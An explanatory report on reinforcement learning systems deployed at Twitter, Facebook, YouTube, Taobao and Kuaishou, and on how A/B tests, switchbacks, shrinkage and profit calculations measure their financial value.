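# Reinforcement learning in production: which deployed systems have shown financial value, and how strong the evidence is

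## What is reinforcement learning, and when does it count as being in production?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to choose actions from the measured consequences of its past actions. Most machine learning in business is supervised, meaning that engineers train a model on examples labeled with the right answer, such as past loans marked repaid or defaulted, and the model then predicts the answer for new cases. An RL system instead receives a number after each action, called the reward, which measures how that action turned out but not how the alternatives would have done. The system has to try the alternatives to find out, and it earns less reward when it tries worse ones. Rewards can also arrive late, so a choice that looks good today may lose money next month.

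Reinforcement learning (RL) is best known from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI Five later beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play them over and over. A company that tries RL on its customers can't repeat an interaction under the same conditions, and its staff often disagree about what counts as success.

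### One decision: send a notification or withhold it

Suppose a social network can send a user a phone notification about a post they might like. The *state* is the information the system has at that moment, such as the post's predicted appeal and how the user responded to earlier notifications. The *action* is to send or withhold the notification. The *reward* could be 1 if the user opens it and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, such as "send if the predicted chance of an open is above 7%". A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a given state. People who opened their last three notifications will probably open more in the coming weeks than people who ignored their last ten, so the state with three recent opens has a higher value.

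Twitter set up its notifications this way. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) included in the state a "streak", which is the number of notifications in a row that a user has opened, or minus the number ignored in a row. Three opens give a streak of 3, and ignoring the next notification resets it to −1. In Twitter's logs, users opened notifications more often than their own average when on a positive streak, and less often when on a negative one.

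The quantity that an RL system tries to maximise is the discounted return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₀ is the reward that follows the present decision, r₁ the reward after the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and a user opens the next notification, ignores the one after it and opens the two after that, the return over those four is 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539. With γ = 0 it would be 1, because only the first reward would count. Choosing γ is partly a business judgement. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the true γ for Twitter may be very close to 1, since the company cares whether someone still uses the app in a year, but a value that high is hard to measure or optimise.

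Waiting weeks to observe a full return would make learning very slow. The standard shortcut updates the value of a state after a single step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

V(s) is the current estimate for the state before the action, s′ is the state that follows, and α (alpha) sets how much one observation moves the estimate. Suppose V(s) is 2.0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The system sends a notification, the user ignores it, and the user's new state is worth 1.9. The reward plus the discounted value of the new state is 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. That is 0.29 below the old estimate, so V(s) falls by a tenth of the difference, to 1.971. If the user had opened the notification and moved to a state worth 2.2, the same calculation would have raised V(s) to 2.098.

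Repeating these small corrections many times passes delayed consequences back to earlier decisions. If people who ignore a long run of notifications tend to switch them off, the state after the switch-off has a value of zero. That lowers the estimated value of the state just before it, then the one before that, until the estimate for the decision that started the run reflects the loss.

To choose an action, the system compares what each one is worth. Suppose the user opens the notification with probability p, and the invented values from above still apply: 2.0 for the user's current state, 2.2 after an open and 1.9 after an ignored notification. Sending is worth p × (1 + 0.9 × 2.2) + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 1.9. Withholding brings no immediate reward and leaves the state unchanged, so it is worth 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80. At p = 5%, sending is worth 1.77, so the system should hold back. At p = 10%, it is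 worth 1.84, so the system should send. The break-even point is about 7%, and a rule like the one quoted earlier could come from this kind of comparison.

### Why not just predict, then apply a rule?

A policy that considers only the immediate reward, such as whether a user opens a notification, would send every notification, because a sent one has some chance of being opened and an unsent one has none. Companies that predict opens instead of using reinforcement learning therefore add rules to limit what they send. Twitter had a daily cap, and its existing system sent a notification only if the predicted chance of an open exceeded a threshold, which was different for each of six user types. Engineers had found the thresholds through a series of A/B tests, which are live experiments that randomly assign users to different versions. This took so much work that they rarely repeated it.

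The RL version also ended up as a table of thresholds, but the team computed them by estimating from logs how streaks affect later opens and then solving for the policy with the highest discounted return. The thresholds varied with the user's streak as well as the user's type. Recomputing them takes a few minutes on an ordinary machine and needs no new experiments.

In a 33-day A/B test against the existing policy, the best RL variant sent 5.79% fewer notifications, raised the open rate by 7.96% and raised daily active users by 0.20%. Two other RL variants cut notifications by about 13% but lost 0.34% and 0.22% of daily active users. The short-sighted policy of sending every notification up to the cap raised daily active users, probably the metric closest to advertising income, by 0.41% to 0.50%. That was more than any RL variant, though open rates fell by 12% to 16%. The share of users who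 kept notifications switched on didn't change significantly under any policy. The harm that RL is supposed to avoid either takes longer than 33 days to appear or is smaller than the argument for RL implies.

Twitter's logs held no record of withheld notifications, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the streak pattern the notifications caused and how much came from, say, people who ignore their phones on weekdays. They assumed that notifications caused 20%, 40% or 60% of the pattern and tested all three versions live. The 20% version did best, but its daily cap was also two notifications higher, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

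The general argument for using RL is that actions can change later opportunities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the examples of a discount that teaches customers to wait for the next one and a driver who is sent across town and so is no longer available where the next passenger appears. Rawat argues that RL adds risk and no return where a simple rule or a classical optimiser already captures most of the value.

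### Bandits, logs and simulators

If an action affects only its own immediate reward, the problem is a contextual bandit, the one-step form of RL. An example is a website that picks one of five headlines for each visitor, where the choice doesn't affect who visits next or how they respond. The system still has to explore, because it sees the outcome only for the headline it showed, but it doesn't have to learn a value function or discount future rewards.

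It isn't always obvious whether a business problem is sequential. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a screening tool built for Facebook's RL platform, which replaced a prediction-based filter for some notifications. The tool fits a model to logged data and checks whether anything about the present state helps predict the next one. If nothing does, the problem isn't sequential. It then checks whether any feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward. If none does, engineers should treat the problem as a bandit or reconsider how they have framed it. The tool relies on rules of thumb and won't catch every mistake, but it caught many badly posed problems before anyone spent money on training.

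RL systems also differ in where their experience comes from. In online learning, the live policy collects data and keeps updating on it. Off-policy learning uses logged decisions made by another policy. A system can also be trained in a simulator, a program that imitates customers or machines. Both bandits and multi-step RL can use any of these sources. Twitter's notification policy optimises for rewards many steps ahead but was learned from logs. According to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, gathers new user reactions and updates its model in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. It optimises a single-step reward, so it is a bandit that learns online.

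Behdin and colleagues criticize most deployed RL systems because they stop learning at launch and resume only when performance drops enough to force retraining. They argue that ignoring a reward signal that keeps arriving lowers performance, because users and markets change, partly in response to the policy's own actions. They cite Lyft as an example of continued learning because it updated its driver-matching values from live outcomes.

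Companies still have reasons to be cautious about learning live. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's approach, cites the infrastructure cost of live exploration, the unknown time it takes to settle on a good policy, and a risk to users with no upper limit. Many systems fall between fully live and fully offline learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes practice as a cycle in which a system does some learning during a deployment, its developers analyze the collected data afterwards, and a redesigned system replaces it.

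Learning from logs is safe but limited. Logs contain no data on actions the old system never took, and a value function can assign far too high a value to those actions. Using logs to choose among finished policies can also go wrong. Rawat simulated a shop with six candidate discount policies whose true worth was known, then ranked them by off-policy evaluation, which estimates from logged data how well an untried policy would do. With a log of purely random discounts, one standard method's ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the policies' true worth, no better than chance. With a log that pooled seven past pricing policies, the correlation rose to 0.70 because those policies had pushed customers into a wider range of states.

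### What counts as production use

A paper can call its system "real-world" because it used real data. A stricter standard with three parts is more useful for judging financial value.

To count as being in production, a reinforcement learning system must make or influence real decisions. Influence is enough because few companies let a learned policy run an entire operation. In most of the deployments that Rawat reviews, the learner supplies one input, such as an estimate of what a driver's location will be worth later, and an older optimiser makes the final choice.

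Someone must have compared the reinforcement learning system live with the method the firm already used. A gain over random behaviour, or over no system at all, is weak evidence of what a firm would earn by switching. Some kinds of live comparison are much more reliable than others.

The effect must be public and measured in money or in units that a reader could convert to money, such as kilowatt-hours, days of stock or bits of bandwidth. Clicks and watch time are proxy metrics, which stand in for money but have no known conversion to it. Twitter's notification test clearly meets the conditions on live decisions and comparison, but its results include daily active users and no revenue figure. The test therefore shows that RL can beat a hand-tuned rule on some measures, but the financial value of that improvement is unknown.

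Games and benchmarks don't meet this standard, and neither do backtests, which score a policy on historical records. Researchers trained and tested an early trading policy on a year and a half of millisecond-level NASDAQ order data, but Rawat classifies it as a contrast case because no live trading took place. A backtest can't show how prices would have reacted to the policy's own orders. In Rawat's survey, gains against live controls range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while gains in simulations and backtests range from tens of percent to more than a hundred. A system trained in a simulator can still count if it was then tested live and only the live result is used as evidence.

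Some cases sit on the border, and people who know the field classify them differently.

Bandits learn from rewards and explore, so a bandit with a measured gain in live use belongs in the evidence. It should be labeled as a bandit, though, because its success doesn't show whether planning for delayed rewards adds financial value.

Methods that differentiate through a simulator are harder to classify. If engineers can write the simulator as a chain of smooth equations, they can use calculus to find the exact effect of each policy setting on total simulated reward and improve the policy directly, with no value function and no trial and error. These methods count as RL if it is defined by its problem, a sequence of decisions with delayed rewards, but people who define RL by its method will call them optimisation, or effectively supervised learning, particularly where the firm's actions don't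 alter the data it learns from. Amazon's inventory system is disputed on these grounds. The financial gain is the same under either definition, so it makes sense to count it and name the method.

The last dispute is whether RL counts as being in production when it trains or designs a product that is then fixed. A frozen policy that still chooses prices every morning is plainly in production. But when customers use a chip whose layout an RL system drew, or a chatbot that RL tuned before release, no learner is choosing actions for reward. Rawat treats both as real industrial use, but as a different kind of evidence from a live controller. In the chatbot recipe Rawat describes, a model writes one response, a second model trained on human preferences scores it, and the episode ends, so the RL step is itself close to a bandit. Such products can earn a great deal, but it is hard to tell how much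 of that income RL added, because they also depend on data, computing power and engineering unrelated to RL.

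## How is a gain measured in a live business and turned into money?

To work out what a new policy earned, a company needs to know how much it would have earned over the same period without the policy. Nobody can observe that figure, so every method uses a substitute, such as a simulated market, the month before launch, another city or a random group of users. The table is ordered from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

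| Evidence | What it rules out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator score | Coding errors and plainly bad policies | The policy can exploit mistakes in the simulator |
| Backtest | Policies that fail on real past conditions | Past customers and rivals can't react to the new policy |
| Off-policy evaluation | The old policy's habit of favouring some actions, if its logs include probabilities | Rare actions leave too little data |
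| Before-and-after comparison | A policy that breaks in live use | Anything else that changed at the same time looks like a gain |
| Difference-in-differences or synthetic control | Changes that hit all markets alike | A local event, or comparison markets on a different path |
| Switchback test | Competition between groups that run side by side | Effects that outlast a switch, and few periods to compare |
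| Randomised A/B test | All earlier differences between groups, apart from chance | Groups that affect each other, and short duration |
| Long-running holdout after launch | Gains that fade, and luck in the original test | An old system that decays from neglect |

The switchback and the A/B test trade places when users compete for the same drivers, goods or budgets.

### Simulators, backtests and logs

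Engineers use simulators and backtests to reject bad policies before using them on customers. Neither measures the financial gain, because no real customer responds to the policy.

Off-policy evaluation gets closer because it reweights real outcomes. Suppose the old policy gave a discount to a random 10% of customers and the new one would give it to 50%. Each logged customer who got the discount then counts 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times, and everyone else counts 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times. The weighted average of their purchases estimates sales per customer under the new policy. Over a series of decisions these ratios multiply, and the few logged sequences that match the new policy end up with nearly all the weight. In Rawat's simulated shop, 500 logged sequences, each covering 40 customers, gave about as much information on some policies as one or two sequences would.

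### Comparing a market with its past or its neighbours

Suppose a delivery company launches a learned pricing policy in city A, and weekly revenue there rises from €100,000 to €108,000. A before-and-after comparison would count all €8,000 as the policy's gain, even if some of it came from better weather or a rival's strike.

City B kept the old prices, and its revenue rose from €90,000 to €94,000 over the same weeks. Difference-in-differences subtracts B's €4,000 rise from A's €8,000 rise, which gives an estimated gain of €4,000. This estimate is right only if A would have grown by the same amount as B without the policy, an assumption that economists call parallel trends.

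B may be a poor match for A. A synthetic control mixes several untreated cities to get a closer match. If city C's revenue rose from €115,000 to €121,000, a mix of 60% B and 40% C had revenue of €100,000 before the launch, the same as A, and €104,800 after it. The estimated gain is now €3,200. A real analysis would choose weights that make the mix track A over many weeks before the launch, but a festival in city A would still distort the estimate.

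The same launch is therefore worth €8,000, €4,000 or €3,200 a week, depending on the method. Companies accept this imprecision when they can't randomise. According to Rawat, Alibaba's shopping site Tmall compared similar products because it couldn't legally charge customers different prices at the same time.

The music service Pandora ran a 21-month randomised experiment on how many ads listeners heard, then tried to recover the long-term effect with non-experimental methods. The resulting estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with some methods that followed the same users over time and controlled for many other factors. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports the case. Pandora compared users, not cities, so the size of the errors may not carry over to city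 comparisons, but the case is still a good reason to rank non-experimental methods below a randomised test.

### How many users does an A/B test need?

Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the policy and chance. To keep chance from swamping the effect, the test needs enough users. The standard formula for the number in each group is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

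Here δ (delta) is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of revenue between users, and the two z values set the error rates. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) describes the usual settings. A test with no real effect should look significant at most 5% of the time (α = 0.05, z = 1.96), and a test with a real effect of size δ should detect it at least 80% of the time (β = 0.2, z = 0.84), which is called the test's power.

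Suppose the average user of a shop spends €10 during the test, with a standard deviation of €30 because most users buy nothing and a few buy a lot. A 0.2% change in revenue per user is then €0.02. The formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 900 / 0.0004, or about 35 million users in each group and 70 million in all. This assumes that the groups are equal in size and that one user's spending doesn't affect another's. A 2% change is ten times larger, so it needs one-hundredth as many users, about 353,000 per group.

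Companies can run a test with fewer users by adjusting for what each user spent before it. If past and present spending have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the variance, and the test needs about 18 million users per group.

Running the test for longer adds limited precision, because the same people come back each day. If each day brought independent data, a 14-day test would have a margin of error 73% narrower than a one-day test. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) found that on YouTube the margin for daily active users was only 24% narrower on average. A business with a few hundred thousand customers therefore can't detect the gains of a fraction of a percent that large platforms report, however long it runs the test.

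Small tests also produce large gains that aren't real. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors converted on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one, a lift of 337% that was statistically significant at the 5% level. They put the test's power at about 3% and calculate that the result had a 63% chance of being false, even using the highest published estimate of how often new ideas work.

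### When the two groups compete

A/B tests rely on one group's treatment not affecting the other group. Marketplaces often break that condition, and the resulting error, called interference, can be large.

A hypothetical city has 1,000 ride requests an hour and too few drivers nearby to serve them all. Under the old dispatch policy, 500 requests become trips. The new policy would raise that to 520 by cutting the time drivers take to reach pick-ups, so the true gain is 4%. The company runs an A/B test with 500 requests in each group. Better matching adds 10 trips in the treated group. The new policy also books drivers sooner, and 5 of the drivers it books would otherwise have served the control group.

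The treated group gets 250 + 10 + 5 = 265 trips and the control group gets 250 − 5 = 245. The measured lift is 20 / 245 = 8.2%, about double the true lift, because each diverted trip counts as a gain in one group and a loss in the other. After a full launch there is no control group left to take drivers from, so the extra gain disappears.

An error of this size is realistic. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) cites an eBay email experiment in which ignoring interference exaggerated the effect about twofold. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports that interference made up at least 32.6% of the estimated effect in an Airbnb experiment with guest fees. Interference usually makes the new system look better than it is. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) proves that, under fairly broad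 conditions, a plain test that splits users overestimates the effect of a full launch. But if the new policy leaves drivers better placed for everyone, control riders benefit too and the test understates the gain.

A switchback test avoids the competition by putting the whole city on one policy at a time. Suppose the company alternates policies every two hours. If each period were independent, the test would compare 520 trips an hour with 500 and recover the true 4% lift. But drivers start each period where the previous policy left them. Say the first hour after a switch to the new policy yields 515 trips because drivers are still badly placed. The first hour after a switch back yields 505 because some are still well placed. The new policy then averages 517.5 trips an hour and the old one 502.5, so the measured lift is 3.0%. The estimate is now 1.0 point too low instead of 4.2 points too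 high.

The remaining error is carry-over. Experimenters usually reduce it by discarding the data from just after each switch, a period called the burn-in. Dropping the first hour restores the 4% in this example but also discards half the data. In the building-cooling trials that Rawat reviews, researchers alternated controllers daily and dropped the two hours after each handover. The right burn-in length depends on how long carry-over effects last, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives a procedure for estimating that from the data.

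Carry-over matters more for reinforcement learning than for most software because reinforcement learning aims for delayed reward, and in a short switchback some of that reward arrives during the other policy's periods. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) warns that analyses ignoring carry-over can severely underestimate an optimised strategy's gain over a greedy one.

Switchbacks also yield few observations. Two weeks of two-hour periods give 168, however many riders the city has. If trips per period vary by 10% after adjusting for the hour and the weekday, the sample-size formula implies that the test can reliably detect only gains of about 4.3% or more, so it would probably miss the smaller gains that most companies are after. Running the test for months creates other problems. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020), which deals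 with advertising, notes that a switchback assumes the market stays roughly the same during the test. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) adds that daily cycles and other launches during the test also affect its accuracy. Ride-hailing companies such as DiDi still use switchbacks because the alternative, though precise, measures the wrong quantity.

Researchers have also tried randomising both sides of a market at once, for example both customers and listings. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proves that, when effects are small, one way of analysing such a test underestimates the effect and another overestimates it. A company that computes both gets a range that should contain the true effect, apart from sampling noise.

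### What happens to the gain after launch

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, while companies care about results over a quarter or a year. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that long-run effects usually have the same sign as short-run ones. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

The size of an effect is less stable than its sign, and a money estimate depends on the size. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the lift in daily active users fell from 7% to 2.5% over time. In Pandora's ad experiment, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. The sign can also change. When Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher by most measures after one month but lower after two years,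 so a learner that maximised clicks over one month would have made the wrong choice.

The direct check is a holdout, in which the company keeps perhaps 5% of users on the old system for months after launch and compares them with everyone else. *SQR* (2018), which sets out a process for rolling out tested features, recommends holdouts in only a few situations, such as when a test shows a large effect on business metrics, because that number will go into financial forecasts.

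In *Holdouts*, written for a company that sells experimentation software, Martini (2023) considers it good news if the holdout shows 80% of the sum of the separate test results, and a sign of a faulty process if it shows 20%. Those figures are a practitioner's judgement, not data. Martini also warns that if engineers freeze the old model while the new one keeps training on fresh data, the old one gets worse and the new one looks better than it is. This matters for learned policies, so the old model has to keep retraining too. A holdout also doesn't remove interference, because the held-back users still compete with the rest.

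### Why winning tests overstate the gain

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly work. With the usual test settings, about 80 of those show a significant improvement. About 22 of the 900 useless ideas (2.5%) also show one by luck. More than a fifth of the ideas that pass therefore do nothing.

The gains from good ideas are overstated as well, because a test result is the true effect plus noise, and results with favourable noise are more likely to meet the threshold for success. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that it also applies when a team tries several versions and reports the best, since the top version may be truly better or may have been lucky in that sample. Twitter's 0.20% gain in daily active users came from the best of several RL variants, so the expected gain from launching that variant was probably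 smaller.

The standard correction, called shrinkage, pulls each result towards the average of past tests. If past effects centre on zero, the formula is:

$$\text{corrected lift} = \frac{V}{V + E} \times \text{measured lift}$$

V is the variance of true effects across past tests, and E is the variance of the noise in the current test. Suppose a test measures a lift of 0.4% with a standard error of 0.2 points, and true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Then V = 0.0225, E = 0.04, and the factor V/(V + E) is 0.36. The best estimate of the lift is 0.36 × 0.4%, or about 0.14%.

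Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* applied this kind of correction to A/B tests that Amazon ran in 2023. The correction reduced the total effect of the launched features on an engagement metric by nearly 60%. The reduction was about 80% for one product group and about 40% for another, so uncorrected results would also have misdirected the budget. The 60% figure assumes that true effects follow a bell-shaped distribution, and it was not checked with repeat tests.

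Meta does have repeat tests, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used 167 experiments rerun on new users to check which estimate from the first run came closer to the second result. A uniform correction like Amazon's reduced the average error by 12%, and one that shrinks very large effects less reduced it by 21%. This supports correcting the first estimate, but shows that uniform shrinkage reduces the largest effects too much.

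Another remedy is to pick the winner using some of the users and measure its gain on the rest. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, used a version of this on 123 Netflix tests. They note that only more users per test, not more tests, removes the bias.

Companies have a reason not to correct inflated numbers, because the numbers make teams look better. *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that judging teams by their significant results can reduce the value of a whole testing programme to zero. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) describes an Amazon product area that switched in May 2024 to corrected estimates for scoring tests and deciding launches.

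### From a percentage to a profit

Published gains come in four units that are easy to confuse.

Gross merchandise value (GMV) is the total value of goods sold through a platform. Revenue is what the company itself takes in, which for a marketplace may be a commission of 10% or 15%. A saved cost adds to profit almost one for one, so €1 million off an electricity bill is worth about as much as €10 million of new revenue at a 10% margin. Freed capital is a one-time release of cash. If a retailer cuts its stock by €50 million, it can use that money elsewhere, but the yearly benefit is only the return on it, which is €4 million at 8%, plus some savings on storage and spoiled goods.

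A hypothetical marketplace has a GMV of €10 billion a year, €8 billion of it through its app. An A/B test of a learned ranking policy in the app shows a 0.5% lift in GMV per user, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. With the same V as before, the shrinkage formula reduces the estimated lift to 0.3%.

| Step | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra GMV, as measured | €8bn × 0.5% | €40m |
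| Extra GMV, corrected | €8bn × 0.3% | €24m |
| Extra revenue | 12% commission | €2.88m |
| Margin after payment fees, refunds and support | 70% of revenue | €2.02m |
| Computing | Assumed | −€0.40m |
| Staff | Three engineers | −€0.90m |
| Exploration | 2% of app traffic sells 3% less | −€0.40m |
| Profit | | About €0.3m |

A press release could truthfully mention €40 million, but the profit is under 1% of that. If building the system cost €2 million, the company would need more than six years to earn it back. If the true lift were only 0.2%, the system would instead lose nearly €0.4 million a year.

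If the treated group in the A/B test included the exploring traffic, the measured lift already reflects the cost of exploration, and the company shouldn't subtract it again.

Scale affects the profit more than anything else in the table. At a tenth of the sales, the margin would be about €0.2 million, less than the cost of one of the three engineers. At ten times the sales, with ten times the computing bill and the same staff, the profit would be about €11 million a year.

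All of this assumes that the test measured sales. If it measured clicks or watch time, someone has to estimate how much a change in that metric changes sales, and the obvious estimate, from comparing users, is usually wrong. If users who watch 10% more video also spend 4% more, a policy that raises watch time by 1% won't necessarily raise spending by 0.4%, because people with more free time may do more of both. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms prefer to estimate the relationship from past experiments that measured both quantities, but that few companies have run enough long experiments.

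## Has it raised revenue from recommendations and notifications?

Several platforms report higher sales or advertising income after adding RL to the systems that choose what users see. The largest of these gains usually come from launches that changed several things at once. The tests that best isolate RL's effect mostly measured watch time or app use.

### How YouTube learns from other systems' choices

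YouTube builds a page of recommendations in two stages. Many programs, called candidate generators, each nominate some videos out of millions, and a ranking model then scores the pooled nominations. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google turned one of these generators into an RL policy. The policy takes a summary of the user's history and gives every video a probability of being chosen. A video that the user doesn't click earns no reward, and the total reward for each choice covers the next 4 to 10 hours.

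The policy learns mainly from logs of choices made by earlier versions and other recommenders, so its training data overrepresents whatever those systems showed most often. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points. The old system shows the worst video 18% of the time and the best one 2% of the time. A learner that weights each logged choice only by its reward ends up choosing the best video 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst.

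The remedy is the reweighting used in off-policy evaluation. Each logged choice is weighted by its importance ratio, which is the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old system's. YouTube's logs don't contain the old system's probabilities, partly because the team doesn't control all the recommenders that contribute to the logs, so a second model estimates those probabilities from the logged choices.

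Some ratios can be very large. If the old system chose a video 0.005% of the time and the new policy would choose it 1% of the time, the ratio is 200, and one person who happened to watch that video for an hour could change the policy substantially. The engineers therefore cap the ratio at e³, about 20, which biases the learning slightly but makes it much steadier.

The last correction is needed because users see many videos at once. Without it, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the single best video and stops distinguishing the second best from the rest. If the policy draws K videos at random, the chance that a video with probability p appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The multiplier is the rate at which that chance grows with p:

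$$\lambda = K(1-p)^{K-1}$$

YouTube used K = 16. A video with p = 1% has a 15% chance of appearing, and its multiplier is 16 × 0.99¹⁵ = 13.8, so a good outcome raises its probability quickly. A video with p = 30% has a 99.7% chance of appearing, and its multiplier is 16 × 0.7¹⁵ = 0.08, so a good outcome barely raises its probability, which leaves more probability for other videos. The formula assumes that a user interacts with at most one video in the set and that each video's value doesn't depend on the others shown with it.

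The team ran a series of live A/B tests:

| Change | Effect on watch time |
|---|---|
| Train on data from random exploration with 5% of users | +0.07% |
| Add the importance ratio | No significant change |
| Add the top-K multiplier, with K = 16 | +0.85% |
| Set K = 1, which removes the multiplier | −0.66% |
| Set K = 2 | −0.35% |
| Raise the cap from e³ to e⁵, about 148 | −0.52% |

Each change was compared with the production model of its time, so the effects can't be added together. The importance ratio nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most popular ranks, and users viewed 0.53% more videos.

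Rawat points out that these tests don't isolate the benefit of planning ahead. Both versions in each test used the same reward over the same number of hours, and no test compared this reward with one for only the immediate click or viewing. The ratio and the multiplier would also help a bandit that learned from the same logs. The controls were earlier versions of the same RL system, so the 0.85% measures YouTube's gain from improving RL, not from adopting it. A different method, which scored videos by their estimated long-term value, beat short-sighted recommendations in a live YouTube experiment, but the gain was again in engagement.

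### Facebook's notification system

Facebook compared an RL policy trained on the Horizon platform with the supervised model it replaced for some types of push notification. The supervised model predicted clicks and interactions. Gauci and colleagues describe the full production loop, which Rawat uses as a template for other deployments.

The loop starts with logging. Whenever a notification could go out, the system records the situation, whether it sent or dropped the notification, and the probability of that choice. Outcomes can arrive hours or days later, so each record has a key for attaching them.

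Horizon stores the outcomes separately and combines them into a reward only at training time, using weights that the product team sets. Suppose an interaction is worth 1, a visit to Facebook that day is worth 0.5, and sending a notification subtracts 0.1. If a notification leads to an interaction and a visit, the reward is 1.4. If the user ignores it and doesn't visit, the reward is −0.1. If the system drops the notification and the user visits anyway, the reward is 0.5. A click model can't account for that last case because it gives no credit for a visit that happens without a notification. A team that wants to value interactions more can change their weight and retrain on the same logs.

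Off-policy evaluation screens each new policy before any user is exposed to it. Horizon runs six estimators on the logs, and on one Facebook dataset they predicted that the new policy would collect about 1.5 to 1.8 times the old system's reward. Live recommender tests usually show much smaller gains, so the predictions are mainly useful for ranking policies and rejecting bad ones.

A policy that passes goes live for a fraction of traffic and keeps exploring a little. It sends a notification if the estimated value of sending exceeds the value of dropping by more than a certain margin, which an automatic controller adjusts to keep volume close to the old system's. Twitter's test showed that simply sending more notifications can raise daily activity, so with volume held roughly steady, a gain probably comes from choosing better notifications.

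The policy retrains every day on the results of its own decisions. In the live test it performed about as well as the supervised system at first and better over the following days, so a company that judged the test on its first days would have rejected the better policy.

Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and in what Facebook calls meaningful interactions. In a second application, notifications to people who manage Facebook pages, earlier supervised models had raised activity but lowered click rates. The RL policy raised daily, weekly and monthly activity without lowering click rates. Gauci and colleagues give no revenue figure for either result, so Horizon is good evidence that RL can replace a supervised system at a large company, but weak evidence of its financial value.

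### Sales gains on shopping and news sites

Shopping sites can measure sales directly. On Alibaba's Taobao, new products have little click history, so a recommender that ranks by predicted clicks is unlikely to show them. Rawat describes an RL system that estimates once a day what showing a new product would be worth over its early life. Its discount factor is 0.5 per day, so a sale three days from now counts for an eighth as much as a sale today. Taobao's ranking system combines the resulting score with the usual click prediction and limits the RL score's weight.

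In a one-week A/B test that began on 26 January 2021, page views of new products rose by 8.67% and their gross merchandise value by 18.03%, compared with ranking by click prediction alone.

The 18.03% gain covers new products only. If new products made up 2% of Taobao's sales, the gain would be 0.36% of the total, assuming that none of the extra sales replaced sales of older products. Some probably did, because every new product that moves up the ranking pushes another product down. One week is also a short test for a system meant to raise a product's sales over its early life. Sales might stay high for months, or they might fall back as soon as the extra exposure ends.

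An earlier e-commerce test covers recommendations more broadly and compares RL with supervised learning. In *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* (2019), a supervised neural network raised GMV by 19.7% over an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen. RL added another 6.8%. But the supervised network didn't explicitly optimise GMV, while the RL reward assigned a GMV value to each user action. The 6.8% therefore reflects a change of goal as well as method, and a supervised model with the same goal might have captured part of it.

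The Polish news site Onet.pl tested the components of its recommender separately. In *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Radziszewski and Ociepka measured the average value of recommended articles on an unnamed business metric. A bandit that learns which articles are popular scored far higher than random choice. Running a separate bandit for each group of similar readers scored 21.6% above the single bandit, and a simple model that picks articles similar to the one on screen scored 26.6% above it. Combining the grouped bandits with the similarity model scored 37.7% above the single bandit, so the bandits added about 9% to what the similarity model achieved alone. The test covered a selected sample of users and only the recommendations below articles, so the figures don't apply to the whole site.

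### Kuaishou's generative recommenders

Since 2025, some of the largest reported gains have come from recommenders built like language models. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has replaced part of its chain of retrieval and ranking models with OneRec, a single model that generates a short code for the next video to show. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model first learns to predict videos that the old system showed. It is then trained with RL, with the aim of improving on the old system's choices.

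For 1% of the users in the training stream, the model generates 512 videos, and a separate reward model scores each one. The reward model is trained on reactions such as clicks, likes and viewing. Training raises the probability of videos that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Each video gets its score immediately, and the calculation doesn't include the user's later sessions, so the method is close to what this report calls a bandit.

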